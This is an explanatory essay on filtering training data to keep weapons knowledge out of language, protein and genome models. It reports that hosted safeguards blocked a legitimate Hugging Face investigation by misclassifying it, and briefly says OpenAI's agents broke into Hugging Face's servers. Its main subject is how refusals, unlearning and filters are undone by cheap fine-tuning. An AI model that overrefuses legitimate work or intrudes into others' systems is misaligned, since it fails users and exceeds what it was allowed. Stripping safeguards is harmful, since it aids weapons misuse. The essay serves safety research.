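By contrast, he thought Constitutional Classifiers gave a high level of protection, and that the company could adapt them to new threats and jailbreaks. He limited the conclusion to chemical and biological weapons, but thought filtering might still make sense for subjects with little legitimate use, or for papers on how developers keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

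The first two reasons form a dilemma, because a filter will either leave in too much hazardous knowledge or remove too much useful science. How serious this is depends on the goal. Wei asks what it would take to make a model "truly unhelpful" with these weapons, which is a very demanding standard. A filter that made the model somewhat less helpful with weapons while removing little useful science would fail that standard but might still be worth having. The filter in Anthropic's published experiment was roughly this kind. Wei holds the classifiers to a lower standard, since he recommends them even though testers have got past earlier versions.

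His point about adaptability is harder to answer. A developer chooses a filter months before anyone uses the model, when it may not know which abilities will matter. If a new threat appears after release, a host with classifiers can respond within days or weeks, while a host that relied on filtering alone would have to wait for its next model.

### If the host has to monitor anyway

In the online discussion that followed, another commenter generalized the point about tools. The commenter imagined a perfect filter that removes all dangerous knowledge and no useful knowledge, works on models of any size, and cannot be undone by further training or clever prompting. The filtered model could still search the web, read what it finds and reason about it, so a user could still get dangerous help. To prevent that, the host would have to either train the model not to give such help or monitor what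 it does. But a safeguard that stops the model from passing on what it has looked up should also stop it from passing on what it learned in training, so a host with a working safeguard would not need the filter.

This argument is sound if the safeguard never fails. For a safeguard that sometimes fails, a little arithmetic shows how much a filter could add. Let *c* be the share of dangerous requests that get past the host's safeguards, and let *f* be the share of the original help that a filtered model can still give, including help based on what it looks up. Without a filter, the share of dangerous help that reaches users is *c*. With one, it is *c* × *f*, so the filter prevents

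*c* − *c* × *f* = *c* × (1 − *f*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the safeguards miss 1% of dangerous requests and that the filter removes a third of the help the model could give. The filter then lowers the total help that gets through from 1% to about 0.67%, a reduction of a third of a percentage point. If someone runs the model without any safeguards, every dangerous request gets through (*c* is 100%), and the same filter lowers the total by about 33 percentage points. The filter does a hundred times as much good in the second case, while the loss to science is the same in both.

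The calculation may overstate the filter's benefit because it treats the two failures as unrelated. A person with the skill and patience to get past a classifier may also be good at finding the missing information and giving it to the model. On the other hand, a filtered model that has to search for dangerous information sends its queries through the host's systems, which gives the host more to monitor. How well models can make up for missing knowledge with information they find or are given is an experimental question. If they do it almost perfectly, *f* approaches 1 and the filter adds almost nothing for anyone.

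### Did Anthropic filter Claude Opus 4?

Another participant in the discussion claimed that Anthropic had removed some weapons-related data from Claude Opus 4's training set to keep the model below the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, but that the finished model was still not clearly below it. If true, this would be rare evidence from a large model that filtering falls short.

Anthropic's documents confirm the second half. The threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 describes a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had a version of the model without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic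 regarded anything up to 2.8 times as an acceptable risk and five times or more as a serious one. Although all the participants made critical errors, the company considered the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

The first half remains unconfirmed. In the card, Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods" on the training data, including the removal of duplicates and "classification". That description could cover a weapons filter or only a spam filter. The company's summary for a much later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, uses the same general phrase. Anthropic also doesn't list data filtering among the measures that protect Opus 4 against misuse, where one might expect it.

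Even if the claim is true, it is weaker evidence about filtering than it seems. Anthropic did not publish a comparison with an unfiltered Opus 4, so a filter could have lowered the model's ability substantially without bringing it clearly under the threshold. Anthropic also gave the model search tools in its tests of weapons knowledge, and people in the planning trial could use Claude's research tools. The tests therefore measured what the model could do with outside information, where Wei expects filtering to help least. They are the right tests for a host deciding how to protect a model with web access, but they provide little evidence of how much knowledge a filter kept out of the weights.

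### What O'Brien wanted to know

O'Brien, speaking for himself rather than the organisations behind his study, welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering. He asked how much the filter had reduced dangerous abilities compared with related useful knowledge. Without both numbers, nobody can tell whether Anthropic faced a large trade-off or used a poor filter. He also asked whether the filter was a list of forbidden terms or a multi-stage process like his own team's.

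He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from nearby fields, or trained the model on extra safe material afterwards. In his own team's experiments, the choice of replacement documents had mattered more than one might expect, and adding general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. If Anthropic had skipped these steps, its broad filters might have looked more damaging than they needed to be.

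He also asked about the tests, since a model can do badly on multiple-choice questions and still complete a practical task with the help of tools, or the reverse. He asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments on broad filtering or had extrapolated from simpler ones. Wei leaves this open, reporting mixed results from broader filters but only predicting the downsides of a sufficiently broad one. Other participants wondered what had changed since August 2025, when Anthropic's published experiment made filtering look promising.

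Wei does not answer these fair questions in his post. He gives no model sizes, test scores or description of the filters, though he may still be right. Anthropic can experiment on much larger models than outside researchers can, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details of tests on weapons. O'Brien's evidence is public and detailed, but it comes from models with about 7 billion parameters, and he said that his colleagues lacked the compute to find out how filtering works in larger models.

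O'Brien also asked who needs the disputed knowledge. If only a few scientists need it and the danger comes from the general public, a developer could give the two groups different versions of a model. This would ease Wei's dilemma, but the developer would have to train and protect a second version.

His most important reply was that a host can reasonably debate whether the benefits of filtering justify the loss of useful knowledge, because it has other safeguards. A publisher of weights does not have them. Wei's post was about Anthropic's hosted models, so the two men disagree less than it first appears. Even if Wei is right that Anthropic should rely on classifiers, it doesn't follow that Moonshot or any other publisher of weights should.

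### What a filter could still add for a host

Hosts' safeguards also have gaps. Anthropic acknowledges that its own are weaker against plans that need only a little guidance, and against routes to a weapon that it hasn't focused on. Long-term monitoring does little to stop someone who needs only two or three answers. Filtering the training data could in principle help here, because it affects the first question as much as the hundredth, but a few isolated facts are also the easiest thing to look up elsewhere.

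The risk of theft is a stronger reason to filter. Anthropic accepts that thieves could run its model on their own machines, without the company's classifiers and monitoring. To make theft harder, the company requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, and it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are so large, this limit should give security staff time to notice a copy in progress. These measures were among more than 100 new security controls, and Anthropic considers theft followed by misuse unlikely.

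The standard Anthropic set for its own controls covers theft by criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not by states that target the company specifically or insiders with privileged access to the weights. Anthropic reasons that these states would gain little from the model because they already have the resources to do serious harm. That may be true of a state that keeps the stolen weights to itself, but if the weights leaked further, people with far fewer resources could use them, and no host could recall them.

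If a hosted model were stolen, a filter would give some protection, but less than Wei's concession suggests, because thieves could train the missing knowledge back in, as users of a published model can. A host also has to multiply that benefit by the chance of a theft. If the chance is low enough, even a modest loss to science could outweigh the benefit.

A host may later decide to publish the weights of a model it had meant only to host. It can add a classifier at any time, but it has to filter the data before pretraining, so a company that wants to keep this option open must accept the loss of knowledge from the start. It can avoid that loss in its main model by training a separate model for release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and filtering only that model's data. This is harder for a company that expects to publish the weights of its main model. If it does not filter before pretraining,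 it will have to remove the hazardous knowledge afterwards or release the model with it.

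## Open-weight language models: which safeguards survive fine-tuning

If a company could reliably remove hazardous knowledge after pretraining, it could train one model on everything, host the full version, and publish the weights of a version without the weapons science. Researchers have worked on such safeguards for several years, but people who hold the weights can usually undo them with a few hundred steps of further training or fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of text. In tests, the effects of filtering the pretraining data have lasted through much more training. But researchers disagree about how the best-known of those tests ended, and an attacker may be able to overcome even this longer resistance for very little money.

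### What happens to a host's safeguards

Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without its classifier safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among the basic difficulties of open models. A developer can still publish a classifier with its model, and a business that builds a product on the model may want to use it. The classifier then restrains the business's customers, but not the business itself or anyone else with a copy of the weights.

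Running a model without a classifier also has legitimate uses. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate. According to CBS News, the safeguards on advanced hosted models had blocked the investigation because they misclassified it as an attack.

Refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but they are easy to train away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* collects several measurements. One group undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of compute, and another group needed only about a hundred examples to undo safety training. Further work showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may damage the model's safety training unintentionally.

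These measurements come from older models, but newer ones do not seem to be much better protected. In October 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published an interview with Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology. Her team tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and she thought many capable actors could do it. Guerra does not name the models or give a price, so the interview supports the general point better than any particular estimate. She also warns against reading too much into the result, because getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials and then build, test and release the agent.

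Most people will never try to remove a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive, and that the concern is about highly motivated people. It adds that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so published weights may also put other developers' hosted models at risk.

An attacker who fine-tunes away a model's refusals can get whatever the model knows. Developers have therefore tried to erase the knowledge itself after pretraining, an approach called unlearning. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal activity is scrambled on hazardous text but unchanged on harmless text. A variant adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted ability and trains the model to suppress it anyway.

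A model treated like this can appear to lack the hazardous knowledge in ordinary use, but further training can bring it back, much as it undoes refusals. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against this, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer could consistently undo the existing techniques.

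### Training a model that never read the papers

O'Brien's team wanted to know whether knowledge a model had never acquired would be harder to bring out than knowledge somebody had tried to erase. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of instructional and specialist material. Filtering left fewer documents, so the filtered models read some more than once to reach the same total.

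The team compared two filters, both deliberately strict. The stronger one used the word list alone and discarded everything it caught. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the last. The weaker filter worked the same way in the first phase, but in the last phase it sent the flagged documents to the classifier, which condemned only 4.96% of the collection. The classifier therefore judged nearly half of the documents caught by the word list in that phase to be harmless:

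(9.36 − 4.96) / 9.36 ≈ 47%

Adding the classifier takes little compute, an estimated 0.83% of what went into training the model, and the word search runs on ordinary processors. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. For a company that can afford to pretrain a model, the lost knowledge matters much more than the expense of filtering.

### What the filtered models knew before anyone tampered with them

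The unfiltered model scored a little over 50% on the biology questions in WMDP. Blind guessing would score about half that, but the team found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. A model can learn such habits from any collection of exam questions, so an ordinary WMDP score may reflect test-taking skill more than knowledge of viruses.

To get a better measurement, O'Brien and colleagues made two new versions of the test. The first kept 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second was a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model did not see the options together and so could not compare them. The team measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and took the most likely one as its choice.

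The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze test, and scored between chance and the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. Circuit breaking, which the team applied to an unfiltered model for comparison, reduced the multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did. So a company that only cared about how its model answers ordinary questions would have little reason to prefer filtering.

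The filtered models showed no apparent loss on the general tests, which covered 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects, everyday physical reasoning, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing a sensible continuation of a story. The team also tested harmless biology with MMLU's high school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP.

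That choice makes sense if the aim is to separate hazardous from harmless knowledge, but as with Anthropic's tests, the harmless-biology score cannot measure how much less useful the model would be to a virologist.

### Ten thousand steps of hostile training

O'Brien and colleagues tested tamper resistance by training the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed, using the 24,453 papers on hazardous biology that accompany WMDP. Each run went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training much better than the models with circuit breaking. The team estimated that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as safeguards added after pretraining. They found no earlier study that had attacked a model of at least a billion weights for as many steps.

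The team also tried milder attacks, including prompts with worked examples and direct interference with the model's internal activity while it was answering.

| Test or attack | Which protected better |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, no attack | Circuit breaking, slightly |
| Cloze questions, no attack | Filtering, slightly |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Prompts optimised by computer | Filtering, on average |
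| Interference with internal activity, multiple choice | Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training |
| Interference with internal activity, cloze | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Filtering, by a wide margin |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Filtering, by a wide margin |

The last row may matter most in practice. When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes and share the results. If circuit breaking is the only safeguard, many of these altered versions will probably have lost it, and someone looking for an unprotected model could download one without doing any training. Filtered knowledge is unlikely to return by accident, because restoring it requires training on that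 subject.

A developer can combine filtering with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking made filtered models harder to attack with worked examples or by interfering with their internal computations, but it added little or no protection against fine-tuning. It also helped when the prompt contained the missing information, which filtering alone could not stop the model from using. None of the safeguards, alone or together, withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

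The team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and added the results to the last phase of training, hoping that false knowledge would be harder to correct than missing knowledge would be to fill in. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology vocabulary to exploit shortcuts in the test.

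Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of content. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and these were not consistently harder to fine-tune back into bad behavior than unfiltered models. They suggest that a model needs no special information to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request. A protocol for growing a virus, by contrast, contains precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. If this explanation is right, a publisher can filter out virology knowledge but can't use filtering to prevent others from making the model willing to discuss virology.

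### Did the filtered model recover?

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes the same fine-tuning run quite differently. According to its introduction, recovering the performance that the filter removed takes up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Several of the paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in O'Brien's study, so institutional rivalry can hardly explain the difference.

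O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were still resisting at 10,000 steps and had not caught up with the unfiltered one. The run stopped there because the team had decided to go through the collection of papers twice, which came to 305 million tokens. With four passes, they might have reported resistance at 20,000 steps. The run shows that the filter withstood that much training, but not how much more would have restored the rest of the knowledge.

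The later paper's price is therefore the price of the experiment. O'Brien's team reported about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which the later paper takes as the total for all four fine-tuning runs, or 34 chip-hours. Two of the runs adjusted all the model's weights and two used a lighter method, so the paper assigns close to 10 chip-hours to one of the full runs. At $5 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $50.

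O'Brien's wording could also mean that each run took 17 hours, which would raise the price to $170. A rough calculation supports the lower figure. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H200 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations of the relevant kind per second. At 34% of that speed, the rate assumed in the later paper's own experiments, the run takes a little over ten hours.

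So $50 is a good estimate for 10,000 steps on a model of this size. Full recovery could cost more, because the filtered models had not caught up by then. An attacker could keep training, but a third pass through the same papers would probably teach the model less, and finding new papers would take more work. Full recovery could also cost less. O'Brien and colleagues say that other attacks would probably draw out more knowledge than theirs did, and a more efficient method might do the same damage in fewer steps.

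The uncertainty hardly changes the conclusion about compute. Even if full recovery took ten times as much training as the experiment, it would cost $500, less than many people pay for a laptop.

### Why a tenfold improvement can cost only $50

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the finding that filtering made a model over ten times more resistant. An attack can still cost under $100 because the older safeguards were so weak. If 10,000 fine-tuning steps cost $50, undoing a safeguard that fails after 100 steps costs 50 cents, and undoing one that lasts for 500 steps costs $2.50. Making such a safeguard last ten or even a hundred times longer is a large improvement in the laboratory, but the attacker still pays little.

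The hostile fine-tuning run used 305 million tokens, whereas pretraining used 550 billion, about 1,800 times as many. The publisher has already paid to teach the model grammar, general chemistry and how to read a scientific paper, so an attacker only has to teach it the missing specialism.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and expertise to run thousands more, and they do not claim that the extra steps are a serious expense. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns that an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

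Larger models cost more to tamper with. Training a model with 70 billion weights on the same amount of text would take about ten times the compute, or roughly $500. A larger model might need more or less text to recover, but O'Brien's team could not test this because all its models were the same size. The chips also need enough memory to hold the model during training, so a hobbyist may be unable to train a very large one even if they could afford the compute.

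### What the price leaves out

The $50 estimate covers only computing. According to a footnote, it assumes that suitable training data is readily available, and some people lack the machine-learning skill to fine-tune a model.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and get significant help from experts. The data would then cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

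The comparison is loose. Much of the WMDP money presumably went on paying specialists to write and check exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. On the other hand, the papers in the collection are stand-ins that researchers consider fairly harmless. Text that would help someone make a weapon may be much harder to find, and a person without training may not be able to tell a useful protocol from a useless one. O'Brien's team says that nobody understands well how the effort of assembling such text relates to what a model learns from it.

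The experiment also favored the attacker in one respect. The team extracted the filter's word list from the same collection of papers that it later used for the hostile training, and the test covers the same subjects. The attacker therefore had almost exactly the missing material, already sorted. An attacker who had to guess what a publisher had removed would waste some effort on text that the model had already seen or that had little to do with the goal.

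An attacker needs suitable training data to restore filtered knowledge, and how much this protects the public depends on the attacker's expertise. An experienced virologist could recognise the relevant papers, but the novices who would gain most from a model's help are the least able to choose them. This is the strongest argument for filtering an open model, because most of the worry about AI and biological weapons concerns people with limited training. The argument weakens if one competent person restores the knowledge and posts the altered model online, because novices can then download it without needing the data themselves.

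Skill may also become a weaker barrier. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that engineering expertise is a fragile defence when AI companies are trying to automate AI research. An attacker could delegate much of the engineering to a capable agent, and tamper resistance would then depend mostly on the cost of the attack. The post seems right about the trend, although an agent running on a host's servers may refuse the job or bring it to the host's attention, while an open-weight agent without its refusals would do neither.

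The price is also for an attack that succeeds on the first try. According to the later paper's estimate, O'Brien's four runs cost about $170 in total, and the team had also spent time tuning its attacks. The researchers could check whether an attack had worked by giving the model a test with an answer key, but a novice has no easy way to tell whether a model has learned virology or only how to sound like a virologist.

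### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A publisher can try to answer some of these questions by attacking its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI had already screened the model's training data with its filters from GPT-4o. It had thought filtering worthwhile even for GPT-4o, a hosted model, so other hosts need not follow Anthropic's reasoning, although we can't infer from that decision how much the filter achieved. O'Brien and colleagues complain that the large developers who mention filtering never give precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

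OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a test the company calls malicious fine-tuning, in which researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For computer security, they trained it to solve hacking exercises. This was a more demanding check than testing the model as released, because it also covered abilities that a user could add.

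OpenAI then compared the altered gpt-oss models with its hosted model o3, which it had judged to be below "High", the level of ability in its safety framework that calls for stronger safeguards. The altered models did worse than o3, so OpenAI could argue that even a determined attacker would not raise gpt-oss to "High". Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

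Comparing gpt-oss with o3 helps in judging its absolute ability but leaves out a difference in access. Someone who wanted o3's help with a weapon had to get past OpenAI's safeguards and risk losing their account, while someone using gpt-oss faced neither obstacle. A somewhat weaker model without supervision could be more useful to an attacker than a stronger, supervised one, so the comparison with other open models is more relevant to what the release changed.

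OpenAI's result is also weak evidence about filtering. The company did not report the same attack on a version of gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data, which would have been expensive to make. The model may have stayed below o3 because of the filter or because it was less capable. Web browsing makes the filter's effect harder to isolate, since the model can look up some of what the filter removed. Allowing browsing was still the right choice for a worst-case test, because nobody can stop people who have the weights from connecting the model to the web.

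O'Brien's team isolated the effect of the filter, but only in models too small for serious work. OpenAI estimated the total risk of gpt-oss, a model that people use, but did not show how much filtering had reduced that risk. To find out how much filtering protects a capable open model, a developer would have to train two large models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, then attack both as hard as OpenAI attacked gpt-oss.

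According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for models that anyone can alter and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

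## Open biological models: filtering where it is most used

Developers of models trained on proteins or genomes rely on filtering more than on any other safeguard, even though the missing material is often already in public databases. To restore filtered knowledge to a language model, by contrast, an attacker first has to find the right papers.

### Models of proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. The training procedure hides some of the letters, and the model predicts them from the rest. Genome models such as Evo 2 learn in a similar way from the four letters of DNA.

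To predict well, a model has to pick up regularities that evolution has left in the sequences, and biologists can use these for other purposes. For example, they can estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein by hiding one position and comparing the probabilities that the model gives to two amino acids:

score = log P(new amino acid) − log P(original amino acid)

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation harms the protein. Such predictions help researchers develop drugs, but they could also help someone choose changes to a virus.

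Laboratories usually publish the weights of these models, which are much smaller than leading language models and so easy to share. Biologists also expect to be able to check and build on each other's work, and running a hosted service for years is a burden for an academic group. A host could do more to prevent misuse. *Know your scientist* proposes that hosts of biological tools admit only users whose institutions vouch for them, screen the tools' outputs, and watch for suspicious patterns over time. None of this is possible once people can download the weights. Training a protein model to refuse requests isn't much of an option either, because it returns amino acids and probabilities rather than conversation.

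Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as humans, out of its training data, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that these exclusions left Evo 2 poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans, and made ESM3-open noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. ESM3-open lost little of its ability with other proteins.

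The developers had to decide for themselves what to exclude. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some developers "make their best guess" (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

### Filtered models and their unfiltered twins

In October 2026, a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the most careful test of this kind of filtering so far. The team trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. For each size, they trained one model on the full collection of nearly 50 million proteins and others on filtered versions.

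Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the collection. Wider filters removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, and then from all viruses. The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones, for a total of 4.8% of the collection.

The team tested how well the models could predict three things: hidden amino acids, the effects of mutations, and which distant parts of a protein touch when the chain folds. The team checked the mutation predictions against laboratory experiments that had measured many altered versions of a protein.

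For mutations, the team compared the model's ranking of the altered proteins with the laboratory's using rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. In the 3-billion-parameter model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 experiments on viral proteins but hardly changed performance on the 186 non-viral experiments. In the folding task, the same model's precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on others.

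A drop of 0.124 is large for these models because they were never very good at the task. On one subset of the viral experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model with the widest filter had a correlation of 0.141. The team's figures imply a correlation of about 0.26 for the unfiltered version, so the filter removed a little under half of it.

Filtering had more effect on larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found with language models. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but only 0.071 for the model trained without viral data. On non-viral proteins, the two models improved by almost exactly the same amount.

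The trade-off between safety and general usefulness is much milder for proteins than for text. Every sequence in the collection is labeled with the organism it came from, so a developer does not need a classifier to find the viral ones. At 650 million parameters, even the widest filter left performance on non-viral proteins nearly unchanged. It removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest filter but increased the loss on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times, so a developer could get much of the effect with a narrow filter.

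Vaccine researchers still bear the full loss, because they need good predictions about viral proteins.

### A loss concentrated in one family

The filter also worked unevenly across virus families, which the average doesn't show. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's loss in predicting hidden amino acids, counting only families with at least 20 proteins in the test.

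In the mutation task, the correlation for retroviruses fell by 0.342, averaged over six experiments. These six therefore contributed just over half of the total drop across all 31:

(6 × 0.342) / (31 × 0.124) ≈ 53%

Retroviruses were the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation prediction had got worse. In two other families, with 14 experiments between them, the correlation fell by less than 0.02. Another family showed a large average drop, but it had only three experiments, so the drop could have been chance.

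The likely reason is that the unfiltered model predicts retroviral proteins better than those of any other viral family, so its performance on them could fall the most. Filtering changes little for families the model would have predicted poorly anyway. The average is therefore hard to translate into a reduction in risk, because the viruses that most worry biosecurity specialists may not be the ones the filter affected much. The team makes no claim about risk. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody has yet established how that relates to the ability to cause harm.

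A more capable model might learn more families, giving a filter more to remove. ESM-2 models are weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models. The team also trained its models for less than a third as many steps as ESM-2's developers did, and the effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped. However, the team trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

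### Recovery for less than $80

The team then trained filtered models on the viral proteins that the filters had removed. At every size, average performance in predicting hidden amino acids and mutation effects returned to the level of the unfiltered model of the same size. The most expensive case was restoring hidden amino acid prediction at 3 billion parameters, which took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring mutation prediction at that size cost roughly $16 to $24.

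These prices are in line with the team's estimate of under $100 for undoing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' language model. The repaired protein models still scored up to 0.136 below the unfiltered model on some viral experiments, and at 650 million parameters they became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins.

Larger models cost more to repair, partly because each training step takes more computation and partly because filtering leaves a larger gap to close. The team suggests that the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, which is possible, but the measurements don't establish how fast it grows. The computing needed to restore the prediction of hidden amino acids rose at least ninefold from 150 million to 650 million parameters, but only three- to sixfold from 650 million to 3 billion, a slightly larger proportional increase in size. If the cost grew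 only in proportion to size beyond that, repairing a model ten times as large as the biggest one would cost up to $800, which a laboratory or a determined individual could still afford.

### What Evo 2 retained

A year earlier, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 itself in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Their set of tests, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts the genomes of viruses that infect humans, the effects of mutations in them, and virulence, meaning how deadly a virus is.

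For the genome test, they fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses from one genus, a group of closely related species, but held one species back. Within 50 steps, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. This took 0.72 hours on an H100, or about $3 at the price used in the protein study. When they held back a whole genus, fine-tuning helped much less. In one family, a longer run improved predictions by about 20% but didn't reach the level for harmless DNA, and in another, predictions didn't improve significantly. Excluding a single dangerous species therefore gives little protection if data on its close relatives remain available, while excluding a wider group gives more.

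Fine-tuning also improved the mutation predictions, raising their average correlation with laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 chip-hours of training, which cost about $116. That brought Evo 2 close to ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But the two models have different designs, and there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. An unfiltered version might have scored well above 0.164, in which case fine-tuning recovered only part of the ability lost to filtering.

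Wei and colleagues also found signs that Evo 2 had some of the ability before fine-tuning. They fitted a probe, of the kind Anthropic uses to screen conversations, to some of the laboratory measurements and tested it on the rest. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159 without fine-tuning of the model, about the same as the fine-tuned model's own predictions. A similar probe for the virulence of influenza in mice reached 0.46 on a different scale of correlation, and fine-tuning raised that by only about 5%.

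This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because the probe itself learns from the measurements. To check for this, the researchers also fitted probes to Llama 3.1, a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's score on mutations was 52.8% higher than Llama's, which puts Llama's at about 0.10, or two-thirds of Evo 2's. Llama's corresponding score for virulence is about 0.26. Evo 2 does seem to contain some useful information about the excluded viruses, perhaps because the genomes of other organisms follow some of the same rules, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

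None of this makes Evo 2 a practical tool for designing pathogens. Wei, Siegel and Henderson's blog post on the work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describes a correlation of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable misuse. The tests show the filter is easy to weaken in a model whose abilities are still limited. They would be more worrying if a later model could model viruses well and had only the same filter as a safeguard.

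### Restricting the data themselves

Fine-tuning worked in both studies because the researchers had the excluded sequences, or sequences from close relatives. Most of these sequences are public, which is why the protein study left the cost of finding and preparing data out of its estimate. The labels that make viral proteins easy to filter out also make them easy to find, so the need for data protects these models much less than it protects language models.

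A filter would last longer if the attacker could not get the data. In February 2026, Bloomfield, Pannu and other researchers proposed in *Science* that governments restrict access to a narrow band of new data on pathogens. In a companion paper, Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls for data that could contribute more to a model of dangerous viruses.

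| Level | Kind of data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
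| 4 | Measurements on variants more dangerous than the known natural virus | Screening in advance |

Level 1 covers roughly what Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out. For levels 3 and 4, researchers would run their programs on the data inside secure computing environments, and only results that had passed a check could leave.

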